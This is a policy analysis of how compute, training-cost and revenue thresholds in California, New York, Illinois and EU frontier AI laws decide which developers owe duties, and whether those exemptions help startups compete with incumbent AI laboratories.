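# Whether frontier-only thresholds in AI law protect new entrants or incumbents

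## Why regulation can protect incumbents, and how frontier-only duties are meant to prevent it

A frontier-only threshold places an AI law's main duties on developers above a numerical line and few or none on those below it. Lawmakers set the line by training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), training cost, company revenue, or a mixture of these. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Three US states and the European Union now have statutes for such models, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, and a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives would add a federal definition. Duties vary by law. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers above the line to notify the European Commission, test their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents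 and keep the models secure.

Lawmakers in many fields use thresholds to match duties to risk and to exempt firms that could not comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of US labour law, which excuses businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from keeping certain records. In AI, supporters of frontier-only laws also use exemptions for smaller firms to answer critics who say that regulation shields established firms from new competitors. They argue that a law cannot do this if small firms don't have to obey it. Whether they are right depends on the particular law and on what they mean, since people use this argument to make at least three different claims.

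### How a compliance cost turns into a moat

Some of the costs of obeying a law grow with the business. A firm with twenty models, for example, has more testing to do than a firm with one. Other costs hardly grow. A firm has to read the statute, write the safety plan and deal with the regulator whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. These are fixed compliance costs, and they take up a larger share of revenue at firms that earn less.

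*Illustration, with invented figures: a law costs every covered firm $5 million a year.*

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue if the law covers everyone | Share if firms under $100 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

Without an exemption, the smallest firm's burden is a thousand times heavier, relative to revenue, than the largest firm's. The smallest firm may sell the business or never start. In either case, the largest firm pays its $5 million but has one fewer rival, so the law has given it an incumbent moat, a barrier to new competitors created by regulation. The exemption removes the smallest firm's 25% burden but doesn't change the next two rows, where the mid-sized firm still pays forty times as large a share of its revenue as the largest firm.

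Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue on behalf of what they call "Little Tech" that compliance rules would force startups to divert money from building products and leave the market more concentrated. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in such startups, so they have a stake in the answer. That does not undermine the mechanism they describe, but the size of the cost needs better evidence than an investor's word. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised the same worry on 30 November 2026 about a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. He said it could impose costs on smaller developers and so favour better-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The proposal he criticised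 already has a threshold, so an exemption answers the worry only if the threshold is set in the right place.

### What training compute measures

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, using large amounts of data. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance to the car's speed.

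Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. To reach the threshold of 10^26 in California's SB 53, a developer would need to run about 10,000 of these chips at that speed for a year. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 in the same time would take about 1,000.

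Lawmakers care about training compute because it has tended to predict what a model can do, and therefore how much risk it poses. Researchers found that a model's loss (roughly, its error in predicting text) falls in a regular way as developers use more compute in training, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it. These links are loose, and Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. For some years, it was still accurate enough for regulators to use in planning. Caputo (2025) describes how they could roughly predict a new model's abilities from the resources going into it, and could aim their rules at the large companies best able to bear them. Caputo also saw growing evidence that this period was ending.

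The other attraction is timing. A developer about to tie up tens of thousands of chips has to budget for them, and it can estimate the total from the model's design and the amount of data before training starts. Most alternatives arrive later. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out, a developer can only run capability tests on a model that exists, and can only count users once it has some. A duty to guard a model against theft during training is not much use if the developer learns afterwards that the duty applied. An early answer also lets a small company find out in advance whether its next model will bring it under the law, and prepare. (Or train a slightly smaller model.)

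### The 2024 case for compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler give the fullest version of the argument. It reflects conditions in mid-2024, when no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. Only one model on the EU market, Inflection-2, had an officially reported figure above 10^25, though outside estimates put a few others, including GPT-4, above that level. Heim and Koessler credited training compute with six advantages, two of which bear directly on competition. Compute tracks capability and risk; it is easy to calculate; it is hard to avoid; developers know it early; outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing a developer's secrets; and it tracks cost.

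Compute thresholds can spare small actors because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million, and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. These figures assume a rather low rental price for chips and exclude salaries and earlier experiments. Only well-resourced organisations could pay for the largest runs, so a high enough threshold would exempt startups, small businesses and academics without their having to apply. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* makes the same point and notes its appeal "from a competition perspective".

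Even in 2024 the two figures did not offer the same protection, because almost no company could spend $70 million on a training run, while a startup with good investors could spend $7 million. Heim and Koessler also recognized that a fixed threshold would cover smaller and smaller firms as computation got cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, which would bring the cost of the $7 million run down to roughly half that by now.

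They argue that a developer may be able to raise or lower a model's benchmark score without changing the model much, but that with a given design and training method, less compute produces a less capable model. A developer that stays below a compute threshold to avoid the law therefore gives up capability, and the public gets a less risky model, which was the law's purpose. This argument works well for a developer far above the threshold, but badly for one that planned to finish 5% over, which would lose very little capability by trimming the training run and might avoid the whole cost of compliance.

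What counts toward the compute total is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether it should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data or to repeat work after a run crashes. They warn that companies would have a reason to choose the answer that keeps them just below the threshold, since different answers give different totals for the same model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no existing regime has set up an independent technical way to verify the compute figures developers report.

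Training methods have also changed. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, because later refinement usually added around 1% to the total compute. Then in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which got much of its ability from later-stage training and from longer reasoning before each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that by mid-2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20% of training compute. According to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Heim and Koessler had allowed that the link between compute and capability might weaken, but they expected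 this to happen slowly.

One modest recommendation is to use compute as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, then use tests of those models to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. Regulators would keep updating the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece published the month after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, defends the filter on competition grounds. It predicts that requiring tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model would put many startups out of business and entrench the biggest firms, because the tests are slow and expensive. That seems right if the alternative to a threshold is universal testing, but a startup founder may be comparing the threshold with no law at all.

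### What a revenue test adds

Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that a company able to afford a large training run can also afford lawyers. Appenzeller and Perault dispute this assumption, which is the most useful part of their argument. AI startups raise large sums because they need to spend them on training. A startup might have fifty employees and almost no sales, but a model as expensive as one from a tech giant. They argue that treating such a company as "Big Tech" because of its computing bill would put it at a further disadvantage to the largest companies.

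Revenue comes later in a company's life. A firm with high revenue has already found customers and can pay for compliance out of its sales, while a startup would be using its investors' money. SB 53 therefore considers both compute and revenue. Its duties begin at a compute threshold, but the strictest apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those strictest duties don't cover a supermarket chain with huge sales and a small in-house model, or a startup that has trained a very large model but not yet sold much.

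Where a threshold is set matters as much as what it measures. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Colorado proposal with a revenue threshold of $5 million, which would have covered many startups, and a Texas proposal with one of $100 billion, which would have covered very few companies. They also concede that a startup with substantial revenue may still be spending everything it has on training.

A revenue test can exempt a dangerous model because its maker is small. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls generic tests of company size "generally undesirable" in AI for this reason, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built hugely influential models while still small. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a middle option, a trigger based on spending, such as $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would exempt small companies but still cover a heavily funded laboratory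 with no sales. The best test depends on whether a lawmaker worries more about burdening such a laboratory or about exempting it.

### Three claims that travel together

The argument that a law doesn't protect incumbents because it exempts small firms contains up to three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that the threshold spares small firms. Checking it requires the text of the law and each developer's training compute and revenue. The law may also cover a small company indirectly, as a downstream modifier, which is a firm that further trains a model someone else built. Compute figures are hard to get because laboratories usually keep them secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes in reporting McCandlish's disclosure. Still, most small firms, such as a company that builds scheduling software on someone else's model, are clearly below the threshold of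 10^26 operations.

Saying that the threshold helps challengers compete is a much stronger claim. It requires that some exempt firms could take business from the leaders, and that the exemption makes a difference to how they fare. The scheduling company is exempt but doesn't threaten OpenAI. For a real challenger, the saving has to be large relative to the other costs of entry. In the illustration, the exemption saves $5 million a year, while a single 10^26 run costs about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, so the exemption helps but doesn't decide whether the firm can enter. Good evidence would be more new developers, more investment in them or more market share for them than under a law that covered everyone. Compared with having no law, an exempt firm can gain only if the law slows its larger rivals.

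The boldest claim is that the duties burden incumbents enough to give new entrants the advantage. Supporting it would require evidence that compliance slows the leading firms or raises their prices enough for customers to notice. The illustration suggests that the burden could fall far short of this. A compliance cost of 0.025% of revenue does not change how a firm with $20 billion in revenue competes. That firm would have to spend $5 billion a year to match the smallest firm's burden of 25%. Delay might matter more than money if a law held back a release for months while an exempt rival went ahead, but showing this would require evidence of actual delays.

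Advocates of thresholds mostly make modest claims about competition. Pistillo and colleagues write of regulating dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. Ball and Ramakrishnan go slightly further and say that a high enough threshold would reduce regulatory pressure toward market concentration. Even then, the law would only do less harm to competition than a broader one, and it would not reduce any advantage incumbents already had.

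### How the answer can fail, and what to check first

A threshold can exempt the wrong firms. If it exempts only small software companies and university labs, and every firm trying to catch the leaders is above the threshold, the exemption does nothing for competition.

A threshold can also create a cliff, where a firm that crosses it by a small amount faces a jump in its total obligations. A startup that was exempt then has to pay the full fixed cost of compliance just as it becomes a serious rival to the incumbents, which paid that cost long ago and had far more revenue to absorb it.

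Developers can respond to a threshold by staying below it. If many do, models or firms will cluster just under the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. Some of those firms will have held back growth that would have made them stronger competitors.

A fixed compute threshold can stop tracking the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give median forecasts of about 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10^26. A rule meant for a few large developers would then cover many. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers train very capable models with less compute than the threshold. Both concerns underlie the current debate in Washington. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, because a 10^26 threshold alone can miss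 capable models. Sacks replies that a bill with the lower figure would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Assessing whether a law's threshold helps competition starts with identifying which developers it covers and which it exempts. The next question is whether any of the exempt firms are real challengers. If none are, the claim that the threshold helps competition fails, and the remaining checks only measure how much harm the law does. If some are, the next step is to find out how much crossing the threshold costs and whether developers are training models just below it, which would suggest that the duties are expensive. The assessment then needs repeating with next year's prices and algorithms, to see whether the threshold still covers the developers lawmakers intended.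 Companies' lobbying is best considered last. It is the easiest evidence to find but the hardest to interpret, because a firm may support a threshold out of conviction or because it applies only to others.

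## Work out which developers each law covers

Which developers a law covers depends mostly on its definitions, which give ordinary words special meanings. A startup with fifty employees can be a "large" developer, and a company with $20 billion in revenue can fall outside the definition of "frontier". Readers can work out who is covered by finding the law's term for whoever owes the duties, looking up its definition, and then looking up each defined term inside it until they reach the numerical thresholds.

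The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework. A large frontier developer is a "frontier developer" that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", which is a model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train.

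Checking only which models a law covers can give the wrong answer about which developers have duties. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), placed duties only on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Its definition of a "frontier model" could include one that cost just over $5 million to train, if the developer made it by distilling a much larger frontier model, which means using that model or its outputs to train a smaller one. A startup with a single $6 million distilled model therefore had no duties under that version.

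### The laws and their dates

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Newsom signed its narrower successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

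New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes. Lawmakers then passed those changes as a separate amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaces the whole of the earlier article with a new one from 1 January 2027. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some of its duties start a year later.

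The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and became enforceable in August 2026. So in December 2026 a developer must obey California's law and the EU's and has a few weeks to prepare for the other two.

| Law | Status | Who owes the main duties | Who owes lighter duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost; also of covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | No lighter tier |
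| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates | Other developers above 10^26 |
| RAISE Act as passed (New York) | Replaced March 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, or of some distilled models, who have spent over $100 million in total | No lighter tier |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | From 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
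| SB 315 (Illinois) | From 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | In force | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, unless they rebut the presumption of systemic risk; also of models the Commission designates | Providers of other general-purpose models |

The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, so a startup can't avoid them by basing itself elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes that scope as "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world".

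### Compute, cost or revenue

All three state laws add up the compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) or other material changes. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training. Counting everything makes the total harder for a small laboratory to predict. If it uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 1.5 × 10^25 for later refinement, its total is 1.05 × 10^26, just over the 10^26 threshold.

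Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, which may be months before it has anything to sell. The law covers only foundation models, which narrows it a little, since these must have broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of possible uses. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defined a covered model as an "artificial intelligence model", so a very large but specialised system could have qualified.

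SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act also used training cost, which developers would have estimated from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A startup using donated chips would therefore have had to count them at market price, as would a large tech company using its own. RAISE counted only the final training run, which left out failed experiments.

A cost threshold helps small firms because they can do more computing before they reach it as computing gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a training run reaches $100 million at roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If prices halve, it reaches $100 million at about 2.9 × 10^26. The drawback is that two developers can train identical models a year apart and only the earlier one has to comply.

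The state laws count gross revenue from every line of business. A laboratory that takes in $600 million and spends $2 billion is over the $500 million threshold despite its losses, and a retailer has to include its grocery sales. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a laboratory that first passes $500 million during 2027 takes on the full duties in January 2028. That delay gives a growing company some time to prepare, but a bad quarter after it passes the threshold doesn't postpone the duties.

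Under the affiliate rule, a developer's revenue includes the revenue of any person or company that controls it, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Without this rule, a large tech company could put its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales and be treated as a small firm. The rule also means that a startup stops being treated as a small firm if a large tech company buys it. It is less clear when an investor counts as an affiliate. Many AI startups depend on money from large cloud companies, and SB 53's definitions don't give a percentage of shares at which an investor gains control. A startup with a powerful minority investor might need legal advice to find out which tier it is in.

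### One condition or a joint test

A law that covers only developers who meet both a compute threshold and a cost threshold exempts more firms than either threshold would alone. Under SB 1047, which used both, a startup that passed 10^26 operations but spent only $80 million would have been exempt, as would a company that spent $150 million on a run of only 9 × 10^25 operations.

SB 1047's cost condition would also have protected startups more securely than its compute threshold. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost figure, which would have risen with inflation, according to Inside Global Tech. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, a startup with a $7 million training run would have stayed exempt.

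SB 53 also has a joint test, but only for the full duties. The EU's only numerical condition is training compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk class. The provider's revenue and the cost of the training run don't affect that presumption.

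### The model or the company

SB 53 has some clauses that classify models and others that classify companies, and the difference matters most to a firm with several models. Training one model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, but the framework and transparency reports cover only its frontier models. A company with one model above the threshold and nine below it must publish transparency reports on only the one. The compute of separate models isn't added together, so a company with five models at 8 × 10^25 operations each is exempt, even though their total is four times the threshold.

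Under the first RAISE Act, if a developer sold the full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the buyer became the large developer. A startup could have taken on the full duties by buying a model from a failing laboratory, even if it had never trained one. The amended Act's definitions contain no such rule. A separate section exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research, as the first version did for universities generally.

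In the EU, a provider's duties depend on its model's status, so a tiny provider of a systemic-risk model is in the same class as Google. Developers can't always avoid the rules by releasing a smaller version. Under the Commission's guidelines, a more efficient variant of a general-purpose model still counts as a general-purpose model (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Separate rules apply to a firm that modifies someone else's model.

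### A fixed line or a rebuttable presumption

A US developer above the 10^26 threshold can't avoid coverage by showing that its model is harmless, but the EU lets a provider try. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the EU threshold or learning that it will. With that notice, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

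A provider contesting a systemic-risk classification has to base its arguments on the model, so having only thirty employees doesn't help its case. Showing that its model is well behind the leaders might help, since the European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. Preparing that evidence would still take technical and legal work, another fixed compliance cost that a small firm pays with no assurance of success.

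The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk. Under Annex XIII of the Act, which the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website reproduces, it must consider the number of parameters, the data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, the number of users and the model's reach in the European market. The Commission presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A small company with a popular model could reach that number quite easily. Designation wouldn't be automatic, because reach is only one of the criteria, but the company can't be as sure of its exemption as it could be in California. If the Commission designates its model, the company has to wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and it needs new reasons.

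The EU's 2026 amendments left the 10^25 presumption unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the passages added or altered by the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, and none are in Articles 51 and 52. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year and put off work on the systemic-risk criteria. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update.

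### One tier of duties or two

A law with one tier imposes all its duties on developers above its threshold and none on those below it. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act worked this way, so a startup that crossed the threshold would have faced the same duties as the largest company in the industry.

SB 53 has two tiers. Every developer above its 10^26 compute threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must also write and follow a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. New York and Illinois copied these tiers and added duties for large developers, including yearly independent audits in Illinois. New York's main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that breach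 their duties.

The two tiers phase in duties for a laboratory whose training runs grow before its sales do, but a company that already has $500 million in revenue takes on every duty at once when its first model passes 10^26.

The EU's lower tier covers much smaller models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that much computing costs about $70,000. Providers' duties in this tier include having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of their training data. These duties are lighter than the systemic-risk ones, but they apply to many small firms, so the claim that the EU Act exempts small developers can be true only of its upper tier.

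### How SB 53 narrowed in 2025

Lawmakers changed SB 53's coverage twice in its last three months, according to two committee analyses. Under the text of 8 July 2025, anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer", regardless of revenue. For a hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed adding a revenue condition of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The same amendments would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. The bill already allowed the Attorney General to redefine "large developer" by regulation to keep up with the technology.

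By the next hearing, on 11 September, the revenue figure had risen to $500 million and the bill no longer required audits. Yearly recommendations to the legislature from the state's Department of Technology had replaced the Attorney General's power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) presents these changes as ways to meet opponents' concerns. It also lists two changes affecting coverage: the bill no longer applied to a large developer's models below the compute threshold, and developers with less than $500 million in revenue now owed a simpler transparency report.

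That last change extended the bill to some developers even as the bill narrowed for others. Under the July amendments, a developer that did not meet the revenue condition was not a large developer and had no duties under the bill. In September, such a developer became a frontier developer with light duties.

*What a developer above 10^26 would have owed at each stage*

| Annual revenue | Text of 8 July | July amendments | Final law |
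|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full duties | Nothing | Light duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties, with audits from 2030 | Light duties |
| $1 billion | Full duties | Full duties, with audits from 2030 | Full duties, without audits |

Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million benefited most clearly, because they moved from full duties to light ones. These firms have customers and could plausibly challenge the leaders. The largest companies also benefited, because they avoided the audits. A startup with no sales did slightly worse than it would have under the July amendments.

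Removing the Attorney General's power to extend the definition probably did little for startups, because the July bill would have barred the Attorney General from extending it to less well-resourced developers, or to those far behind the frontier, without new legislation. The power would have been more useful against a rich company that had found a way to build leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Under the final law, only the legislature can extend coverage to such a company.

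New York's changes also helped some startups and hurt others. Hochul objected in her memorandum that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version replaced the training-cost test with California's definitions. A startup that spends $120 million on a run above 10^26 now has light duties instead of full ones. If the same run cost $70 million, the startup would be worse off than under the original bill, because the old cost test would have exempted it completely.

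### Four developers under every law

Running the same companies through each definition shows how much these choices matter. The four developers here are invented:

- A new laboratory has no revenue and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.
- A mid-sized firm has $300 million in revenue and a model at 3 × 10^25.
- A retailer has $50 billion in revenue and has trained its own model at 1.5 × 10^26.
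- An established laboratory has $20 billion in revenue, and all its models are at 8 × 10^25.

Suppose that each developer trained general-purpose models from scratch, offers them in all these places and has no affiliates. Suppose also that computing costs $70 million per 10^26 operations, as Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024. The new laboratory's training run then costs $140 million and the retailer's costs $105 million.

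| Law | New laboratory | Mid-sized firm | Retailer | Established laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Full duties | Exempt | Full duties | Exempt |
| SB 53 | Light duties | Exempt | Full duties | Exempt |
| RAISE Act as passed | Full duties | Exempt | Full duties | Exempt |
| RAISE Act as amended | Light duties | Exempt | Full duties | Exempt |
| SB 315 | Light duties | Exempt | Full duties | Exempt |
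| EU AI Act | Full duties unless it rebuts | Full duties unless it rebuts | Full duties unless it rebuts | Full duties unless it rebuts |

Several of these answers could easily change. The retailer is only $5 million over the cost threshold in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, so a 5% fall in cloud prices would exempt it. If prices halved, the new laboratory's run would cost $70 million, and the laboratory would also be exempt under both. If the retailer's model only forecast grocery demand, it would not be a foundation model, and the three current state laws would not apply to the retailer.

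The mid-sized firm's duties under SB 1047 depend on where its model came from. If it had used the same 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune someone else's covered model, at a cost of $21 million, it would have exactly met the fine-tuning test and owed full duties.

A small increase in training would affect the established laboratory most. Another 2.1 × 10^25 operations would take one of its models past 10^26. Its revenue is already far above $500 million, so the laboratory can foresee that it would go from no duties to full duties in California, and in New York and Illinois from 2027.

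### Where the laws disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over the established laboratory. It is the richest AI company of the four and the most obvious incumbent, yet all the state laws exempt it, while the new laboratory with no revenue owes duties under every one of them, though only light ones in the current laws. A compute threshold favours whoever needs less compute, and a company with years of research behind it may need much less. The example is plausible, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations. A single model above the threshold would still make such a company a large frontier developer and end its exemption.

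The EU and the states also treat the mid-sized firm differently. Its model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, is well below the American threshold but three times the European one. The firm has no obligations in California, but the EU puts it in the same class as a company with more than sixty times its revenue, unless it can persuade the Commission that its model is an exception. This firm matters most to the worry that regulation hurts companies trying to catch up. Supporters reply that small developers are exempt, but for this firm that is true only in the United States. The federal proposals to use 10^25 could change that, depending on whether they also include a revenue condition.

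The American laws treat the new laboratory differently. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have imposed full duties on it because of its expensive training run, while the current state laws impose them only once its revenue is high enough. Until then, it doesn't have to publish a safety framework, even if its model is one of the largest in the world. California's lawmakers acknowledged this problem in SB 53's findings, where they wrote that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

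## Check whether the exempt firms are real challengers

An exemption helps competition only if it covers firms that could take customers from the leaders. The most likely candidates are well-funded labs with few sales, firms that modify other developers' models, large companies from other industries, and foreign developers of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download).

### Laboratories with money but few sales

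Reflection AI, a New York company founded in March 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, is the kind of firm a revenue test protects. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports a $25 billion valuation and two computing deals in the summer of 2026, worth $6.3 billion and $1 billion. But the company didn't unveil its first model until 5 October 2026, so it almost certainly earned less than $500 million in 2025, the year that counts for SB 53's revenue test. Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, is at a similar stage and released its first model in July.

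Reflection could plausibly take business from the leaders even without the best model. In the company's own tests, Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from July that already has a successor. But Forlini says large companies are increasingly choosing open models to control costs and keep their data private, even though these models often perform worse than closed ones. Reflection also has agreements to supply the US Department of Energy and Department of War.

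Whether SB 53's revenue test helps Reflection depends on how much compute the company uses. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it trained Beam over two months on several thousand high-end chips. Suppose it used 5,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, about three times the rated speed of the A100. Over 60 days that comes to 2.6 × 10^25 operations. Even if this rough estimate is off by a factor of two in either direction, Beam took more than the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than California's 10^26.

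If so, Reflection has no obligations under SB 53 yet, and would have none even without the law's revenue test. The test would start to matter if Reflection trained a larger model, which it can afford to do. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the value of its two computing deals would pay for about a hundred training runs of 10^26 operations.

With a model that size and little revenue, Reflection would have only the light duties. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, lists what the basic transparency report must contain: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most companies would put this information on a product page anyway. Reflection would not need to write a safety framework, review it every year or send the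 state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

This relief is temporary, because investors who value a company at $25 billion expect it to earn far more than $500 million a year. Lawmakers could also end it sooner. Neil Chilson, a critic of SB 53, advised firms to plan as though the exemption "will narrow or vanish" (*More on SB 53*, Out of Control).

The EU offers Reflection no such relief. Uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market there, and Reflection has put Beam on Hugging Face, the main repository for open models. The EU excuses some open-source developers from documentation duties and from appointing a European representative, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these exemptions don't apply to models in the systemic-risk class. If the estimate above is right, Reflection has full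 duties in Europe on its first model, unless it persuades the Commission that Beam is an exception.

### Mistral, the European case

Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models, faces the same rule in its home market. Its September 2026 funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, reports that it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The company has more than 125 large customers, including Airbus and HSBC. The announcement gives no revenue figure, but the EU's test doesn't depend on revenue.

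Mistral's compute is harder to determine than its funding. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, guessed that that year's Mistral Large model had cost more than $10 million to train. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $10 million buys about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, which would put the model over the EU threshold. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected.

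Mistral released a newer model, Mistral Large 3, in December 2025. The European Open Source AI Index lists it with 675 billion parameters and no information about its pre-training data, so an outsider can't tell from these figures whether it passed the threshold of 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter in use for each token, or fragment of text. If the model used all its parameters on every token, it would reach the threshold at 2.5 trillion tokens. Many recent large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and if Large 3 used a tenth, it would need 25 trillion tokens.

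When a laboratory doesn't publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, has checked whether the model's test scores are at least as high as those of the weakest models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. This is a sensible way to find models that may have crossed that threshold, but it becomes less reliable as better algorithms let smaller training runs reach the same scores.

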